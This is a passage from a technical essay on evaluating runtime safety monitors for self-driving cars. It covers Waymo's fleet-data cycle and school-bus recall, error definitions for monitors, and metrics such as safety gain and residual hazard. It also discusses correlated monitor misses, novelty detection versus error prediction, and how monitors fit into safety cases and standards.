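Driving tests for a retrained model must include perception. Mauritz's simulations gave the assistant exact positions, so their results would be the same however badly the new model detected pedestrians.

The 2026 cage separates the two logs less strongly. Aslam and colleagues want to use recordings from both monitors to retrain the perception models. The function monitor saves the raw sensor data and the conflicting outputs, but somebody still has to label the scene.

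If engineers put every recording into the training data, they have none left for an independent test. They should first divide the recordings into training and test sets, keeping all images of one event in the same set because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. For a case like the pedestrian lying down, they could train on some people and places and test on others.

### Learning from fleet data

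Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs a similar cycle on a much larger scale. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a cycle that starts with the Critic, a set of AI models that search driving logs for poor behaviour. Waymo then generates better behaviour for those events, trains the driving software on it, and tests the result in simulation. The Critic checks the fixes, and Waymo puts the new version on the road only after a safety review. By August 2026, Waymo was also using feedback from riders and communities to find events, and automatic labelling to sort the data.

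The Critic's flags resemble Mauritz's log of violations more than his log of untested situations, since the Critic mainly evaluates how well the car drove. Waymo also has less need to reconstruct a scene from coarse bands. The Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) introduced in February, can follow a real event and then continue it with generated camera and laser images. In one example, the car evades a vehicle driving the wrong way. The continuation is still a model's prediction, so engineers need to check its realism, as with any other simulator.

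The driving software, the simulator and the Critic could also share errors, because all three build on the same foundation model. If that model represents a type of scene incorrectly, the simulator may present it wrongly and the Critic may accept the wrong response. People outside this cycle provide a further check. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes a steering committee and a safety board that take part in decisions about readiness.

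A recall over school buses shows how hard it can be to confirm a repair. Waymo stated in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, that its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing. The cars could move off because the software was designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. This is a design fault, since that aim overrode a traffic rule. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covered software from the 20 August 2025 release up to, but not including, the 5 November release. The starting date suggests that an update introduced the problem.

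Waymo said it had repaired the affected vehicles by 17 November, but CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reported another citation in Austin after the fix. The NTSB, the US accident investigation board, is examining further incidents there from 12 and 14 January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix had been adequate. Most of the incidents occurred after Waymo declared the fix complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

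NHTSA has yet to determine why the incidents continued. Whatever the cause, engineers should test such a repair on many variations of the recorded scenes, for example with longer stops, children crossing or a second bus behind the car. They should also keep counting the original violation on the road, using a monitor with the rule "do not pass a school bus while its lights are flashing". It would log every violation in which the car detected the lights, including those that citations miss because nobody noticed or reported them.

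Cars on the road keep the old fault until a repaired version has passed its tests. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports that Waymo stopped driving on motorways while it worked on a fix, after its robotaxis had entered closed motorway construction zones at least 13 times. With Mauritz's monitors, engineers could apply a narrower restriction. After confirming a violation, they could delete the matching situations from the store in every car, so that the quantitative monitor treats them as untested until the new version passes.

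## Judging whether the pair of monitors works

The two monitors detect different things, so an assessor needs a separate definition of error for each. The assessor also needs a single measure for the pair, because both monitors can be accurate by their own definitions without making the car safer.

### What counts as an error

| Monitor | Missed alarm | False alarm | Ground truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
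| Qualitative, with driving rules | The action breaks a requirement, but the monitor accepts it | The action meets every requirement, but the monitor rejects it | True positions and speeds of all vehicles, and an independent reading of the rules |
| Qualitative, comparing perception models | A model is wrong about an object in the safety area, but the monitor reports agreement | Both models are right, but the monitor reports a conflict | Labels for every object in the scene |
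| Quantitative, with a store of passed tests | The current software has passed no equivalent test, but the monitor reports "tested" | The software has passed an equivalent test, but the monitor reports "untested" | The test archive for that software version, and a definition of "equivalent" |
| Quantitative, with a learned detector | The scene contains something absent from the training data, but no alarm follows | The scene is familiar, but the monitor raises an alarm | A catalogue of the training data, and labelled test scenes |

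The ground truth has to come from a source independent of the car's own perception software. If the assessor takes vehicle positions from that software, a vehicle that the radar missed will be absent from both the monitor's input and the ground truth. A simulator supplies the true positions, and on a test track a separate positioning receiver in each vehicle can supply them.

To judge the monitor that checks situations against the store of passed tests, the assessor has to compare the measured speeds and distances in each situation with those in the tests. If the car passed a test with a 100 m gap and the monitor reports a 4 m gap as tested, that is a missed alarm. Checking the monitor against the store itself would not reveal this error, because an exact comparison that works correctly always agrees with its own list, however coarsely the list describes situations.

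An alarm that comes too late for braking to help should count as a miss, and a hazard that lasts for 30 frames should count once.

Some bad outcomes are not errors by either monitor. If the requirements permit a dangerous action in a tested situation, the car may crash even though both verdicts are correct. The quantitative monitor can also make the car useless by correctly flagging thousands of harmless situations as untested.

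### Hazards prevented, hazards caused and time lost

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) defines three measures that cover such cases. *Safety gain* is the hazard without the monitor minus the hazard with it. *Residual hazard* is the hazard that remains with the monitor in place, compared with perfect perception. *Availability cost* is the loss in the system's ability to do its job. For a car, this could be lost driving time.

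Suppose the driving software has 100 collisions in 10,000 simulated drives. Activating both monitors prevents 60 of those collisions, but emergency braking causes 15 new ones. The safety gain is 60 − 15 = 45 collisions, and the residual hazard is 55. An assessor who counted only successful alarms would report that the pair prevents 60% of collisions, although the total fell by 45%.

Whether a monitor is judged to work can depend on what is counted. Guerin and colleagues ran 53 simulations in which a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while faults such as smoke or glare disturbed the camera image. Their monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or if detections jumped implausibly between frames.

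| What they scored | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors of the pedestrian detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor catches three quarters of the detector's errors and raises few false alarms per frame. In driving tests, it prevents half of the accidents but removes 80% of the driving time. "Half" is a rough estimate because there were only about eight accidents, four of them prevented. The 80% is probably too pessimistic for a real car, because each run ended at the first alarm. Still, even occasional false alarms add up over many frames, enough to interrupt most drives.

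A monitor can also make the system less safe, which is a negative safety gain. In Guerin and colleagues' example of a drone making an emergency landing, rejecting a good landing site can leave the drone with a worse one. The equivalent for a car is a needless hard stop with another vehicle close behind.

### Running the same drive with and without the monitors

To count prevented and caused collisions, an assessor has to know what would have happened without the monitors. Simulation makes this possible:

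1. Choose scenarios in the proportions in which the car will meet them. Add rare hazards as a separate set and report their results separately.
2. Run each scenario four times from identical starting conditions: with no monitor, with each monitor alone, and with both.
3. Let every alarm trigger the reaction planned for the real car, and include following vehicles that respond to it.
4. Count the collisions prevented, the collisions caused and the driving time lost.
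5. Repeat all of this when the driving software, a monitor or a reaction changes.

The four runs show what each monitor adds to the other. If the qualitative monitor alone prevents 55 collisions and the pair prevents 60, adding the quantitative monitor prevents five more. The assessor can weigh those five against the driving time lost because of it.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, used a stricter form of pairing. They recorded a simulated car's drives without a monitor, then replayed the same actions with a laser-based monitor running, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash. In a free run, an early false alarm could slow the car so that it never met the hazard, and this lucky escape would be counted as the monitor's success. The replay avoids this problem but leaves out every crash that a false alarm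 might cause, so an assessor needs replays to measure detection and free runs to measure the net effect.

The fifth step of the procedure may look excessive, but their results are a good argument for it. They tested five training stages of the same driving network, each in 2,400 scenarios, and never changed the monitor. These are the results for two of the stages in dense vehicle traffic:

| | Earlier network | Later network |
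| --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Training made the driving network safer on its own, but it made the complete car, with the monitor included, less safe. The network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could prevent, so the remaining crashes were harder for the monitor to prevent. An engineer who assumed that the monitor still worked as well as before would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per km across all traffic levels, but the actual average was 0.174.

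A car that crashes every couple of kilometres is far from a usable product, and Terrosi and colleagues present the numbers only as proof that the effect can occur. But the reason it occurs is general. Popov and Strigini (2010) show in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* that a checker's success rate depends on both the checker and the failures that the checked component produces. A success rate measured with last year's driving software is therefore weak evidence of how well the checker will work with this year's software.

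### When both monitors miss

Suppose each monitor misses 10% of hazards. If the misses are independent, both miss the same hazard in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. If they are not, the joint miss rate is:

P(both miss) = p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

Here p is each monitor's miss rate, and ρ is the correlation between the monitors' misses, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are identical.

| Correlation ρ | Hazards missed by both, out of 1,000 |
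| --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 19 |
| 0.3 | 37 |
| 0.6 | 64 |
| 1 | 100 |

One monitor alone misses 100 of 1,000 hazards. Adding a second monitor with the same miss rate would remove 90 of those misses if the two monitors' misses were independent, but only 36 if their correlation were 0.6. When the miss rates are equal, the correlation equals the share of an independent second monitor's benefit that is lost.

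As with the two perception models, a common cause alone can make the monitors' misses highly correlated. If dense fog causes half of each monitor's misses and the rest are independent, both monitors miss the same 5.3% of hazards. Anything missing from the situation description that Mauritz's two monitors share has the same effect as the fog.

Nobody has measured this correlation for the Clausthal monitors, but related measurements are discouraging. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) tested image classifiers trained with separate data, different architectures and different starting weights, and found that their errors still had a correlation of almost 0.6. Special training could push the average correlation to zero but made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different simulated sensors reduced the correlation more efficiently,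 though not enough to match independent systems. These were small academic image tasks, so the 0.6 doesn't transfer directly to a car.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) is more optimistic and argues that some pairs of sensors have completely uncorrelated errors, though it acknowledges that fog, heavy rain and snow seem to affect both cameras and laser scanners. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) concludes that using different sensor principles can often reduce common causes of poor performance but cannot remove them entirely. That seems the safer assumption for an assessor, who should measure joint misses directly. With 1,000 varied hazards, the assessor would expect 10 joint misses if the monitors' misses are independent and 64 if they have a correlation of 0.6, which is an easy difference to see. With 100 hazards, the expected counts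 are about 1 and 6. To show at 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below 1%, the assessor needs about 300 independent hazards with no joint misses.

A low miss rate also tells an assessor little if the monitor raises alarms almost all the time. Mauritz's quantitative monitor classified almost the whole A2 drive as untested, so it would have flagged nearly every hazard on the drive, as would a warning light that is always on. An assessor should compare each monitor with one that raises the same number of alarms at random.

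### Does unfamiliar mean wrong?

The most serious objection to the quantitative monitor is that a network may handle an unfamiliar input correctly and a familiar one wrongly. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), some of whom also worked on the three safety measures, argued in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should judge monitors by how well they catch the monitored network's errors.

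Researchers tested what a perfect novelty detector would achieve. They knew which images came from outside the training data, so they could simulate a detector that flagged all of those and nothing else. They did this for two image classifiers and 27 collections of unfamiliar images, which included new kinds of object, altered brightness and deliberate attacks. Even for new kinds of object, where every answer by the classifier is wrong by definition, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half of the experiments, because the classifier also made errors on familiar images.

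Errors on familiar objects could make up a much larger share of all errors on a road than in a test set, because unfamiliar objects are rarer on a road. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 6% of 10,000 familiar images and on all of 100 unfamiliar ones. A perfect novelty detector would catch only the 100 errors on unfamiliar images, which are 14% of the 700 total.

Two tests from 2026 compare novelty detection with monitors that look for errors directly. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network made errors on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the permitted range. Another flagged images with unusual brightness, saturation, entropy or edges. The third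 compared the network's internal values with those from its correct detections. Figures in the table below are percentages of the whole test set, and the last column gives the result expected from rejecting the same number of images at random.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Errors caught at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| Novelty | 4.1% | 15.0% | 3.9% |
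| Signs of error | 4.0% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 8.2% |

Only the monitor for signs of error clearly did better than chance. Together the three monitors caught about half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images to do it. Dario and colleagues conclude that the three types complement each other, but combining random rejections would also catch more errors in much the same way. They also say that the loss of availability is still too high for safety-critical use.

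The results were very different on damaged images. With the strongest artificial noise, the network failed on 81.6% of images. The novelty monitor rejected every image, but the monitor for signs of error caught failures in only 4.7% of them, apparently because the noise disturbed the internal values it relies on. In the thickest artificial fog, the network was still right on 71% of images, but the novelty monitor rejected 95% of them.

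In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested monitors for a network that plans a car's path from camera images. They counted a planned path as a failure if it was on average more than 2 m from the human driver's path, or if it led to a collision that the human avoided. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. A monitor that assigned risk scores at random would have an expected AUROC of 0.5.

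| Monitor for the path planner | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Novelty of the camera features | 0.50 |
| Novelty of the bird's-eye-view features | 0.53 |
| Error predictor using the planner's internal values | 0.84 |
| Error predictor using vehicle state, driving command and planned path | 0.90 |

Novelty was useless here, but an error predictor worked well without access to the planner's internals. Discarding the fifth of the frames it rated riskiest reduced the failure rate among the rest from 31% to 17%. This is encouraging for the dependability cage, which also reads only inputs and outputs.

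There are reasons to be cautious about the high scores. A path that differs from the human driver's by more than 2 m may be safe, for instance if the car is only a little slower. For plans that came within 1 m of another road user, the predictors scored only about 0.70. When Advani and colleagues had the monitors predict errors in the planned direction of travel, the predictors had learned mostly to tell turns from straight driving, and within sharp turns they were close to chance. Novelty detection did better when the task was mapping the lanes, scoring 0.73 against 0.83 for the best error predictor. The test data came from the same collection as the training data, so they probably contained few really unfamiliar scenes. Advani and colleagues call for tests on other kinds of change.

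### What remains of the quantitative monitor

A defender of the pair can reply that the quantitative monitor was never meant to predict errors. Mauritz limits claims about the vehicle's safety to traffic situations that engineers have verified in simulation. Outside those situations, good behaviour is weak evidence that the vehicle is safe. If a car drives through 200 untested roundabouts without an error, its true error rate there could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. That rate would be unacceptable for a manoeuvre the car performs every day, and an error predictor that raised no alarm at any of the 200 roundabouts would not lower that limit much.

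An error predictor also needs evidence that it works. Its developers usually train it on known failures, as *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) does with missed people, and measure its accuracy on scenes they have collected. It may still not work in a new kind of scene, just as the system it monitors may not. The noisy runway images show how badly a predictor can perform in such a scene.

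The objection also applies less to the pair than to a novelty detector alone, because the qualitative monitor is meant to catch wrong behaviour in familiar situations. Mauritz's store also leaves out situations from failed tests, and Guérin and colleagues recommend a similar step for learned monitors. When they fitted a monitor without the training images that the classifier got wrong, the share of errors the monitor caught rose from 75% to 77%. The objection applies much more strongly to the learned version of the quantitative monitor.

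On balance, the objection is right about how the vehicle should react. In ordinary traffic, unfamiliarity is weak evidence that the vehicle should brake now, and a violated rule or a good error predictor is a better trigger. Severe disturbances such as heavy sensor noise are an exception. The reply is right that a record of passed tests can show which situations the manufacturer may call safe and which test to write next, which an error predictor can't do. A designer with room for three monitors could use all of them, and trust the error predictor less whenever the quantitative monitor reports an untested situation.

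### Other ways to build a monitor

The pair also has two simpler alternatives. One is an operating-condition check, which tests whether the car is within its operational design domain. The other estimates the uncertainty in the perception software's output.

| Design | What it checks | What it can easily miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating-condition check | Whether road type, weather, speed and similar values are within set limits | Errors and untested traffic within the limits |
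| Uncertainty estimate | How unsure the perception model is | Confident errors, and objects the model did not detect at all |
| Trained error predictor | Whether the present case resembles earlier failures | Kinds of failure absent from its training |
| Qualitative monitor | Whether the action breaks a written rule, or the models disagree | Hazards without a rule, and errors the models share |
| Quantitative monitor | Whether the situation occurred in a passed test, or resembles the training data | Errors in familiar situations |

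An operating-condition check is similar to the quantitative monitor but much coarser. If the manufacturer permits driving on dry motorways in daylight, the check would accept the whole A2 drive in good weather, even though Mauritz's original tests contained no three-lane road. It would rarely interrupt the car, and engineers can verify its few rules thoroughly, which Dario and colleagues regard as an advantage for certification. It often uses extra sensors, such as satellite positioning, so its errors should overlap less with those of a camera-based monitor.

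But permitted conditions are a poor guide to what developers actually covered. When Dario and colleagues checked the synthetic training images for the runway detector, only 64% fell within the operating conditions they had defined. They removed the rest before training. The opposite mismatch, a permitted condition with no data, is more dangerous, and the quantitative monitor is meant to detect it. It seems sensible to use the operating-condition check to determine where the car may drive itself, and the quantitative monitor to find gaps within those limits.

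Uncertainty estimates are attractive because many networks already produce a confidence value. Other methods compare several networks, which makes them similar to the function monitor. *TRIM* points out that a detector can be confidently wrong, and if it misses an object completely, there may be no detection to give a low confidence to.

### What the pair can add to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. For a car with monitors, the argument may multiply the driving software's hazard rate by the share of hazards that the pair of monitors misses. An assessor should accept this argument only with joint tests of the current software, monitors and reactions. If the software creates one hazard in 10,000 km and the pair misses 1% of hazards, the calculation gives one unhandled hazard in a million km. This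 is easy to calculate because engineers can measure both numbers separately. The argument fails if the 1% was calculated by assuming that the monitors miss hazards independently, or if the driving software has changed since the measurement. It also leaves out hazards that the reactions cause.

The pair can support more modest claims. The qualitative monitor can provide evidence that the car obeys a particular rule, along with the monitor's measured miss rate for that rule. The quantitative monitor can check the assumption about how much of the driving takes place in tested situations, which the rest of the case depends on.

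Suppose the safety case relies on the earlier example, in which 6% of traffic was untested and the overall error rate was 0.214%. If the fleet moves to a new city and the logs show 15% untested driving, the same calculation gives an error rate of 0.385%. The argument for the car's safety no longer holds, even though nothing in the car has broken and there may have been no crashes. The manufacturer should restrict the service until new tests cover the untested situations. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) likewise proposes that a high-risk alarm may require engineers to reconsider the safety case as well as change what the system does.

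The evidence for the pair is still too limited to support such a case. Mauritz's motorway study and the ID.3 trial both came from TU Clausthal, and the trial produced no error rates. The tests by Dario, Advani and Terrosi and their colleagues come from other groups, but they cover related monitors, not this pair. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) is a useful model for the missing study. It scores a monitor for driving perception by safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost, and includes a safety case for one scenario, a stopped car ahead.

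Standards and regulations call for monitoring after release, but mostly as a process at the manufacturer rather than a device in the car. ISO 21448 calls for manufacturers to look for new hazards in the field and respond to them. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles, including measures during operation. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents and report critical ones to the approval authority. None of the three prescribes a qualitative and a quantitative monitor.

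The pair's logs could supply much of the data for these processes, including violations that caused no accident. But the logs do not show how to argue that learned perception is safe in the first place. Aslam and colleagues write that the car industry still lacks standard procedures for this, because ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 depend on complete requirements. Until it has them, a manufacturer has to justify its own error measures and acceptable limits, and an assessor has to judge that justification as well as the monitors.
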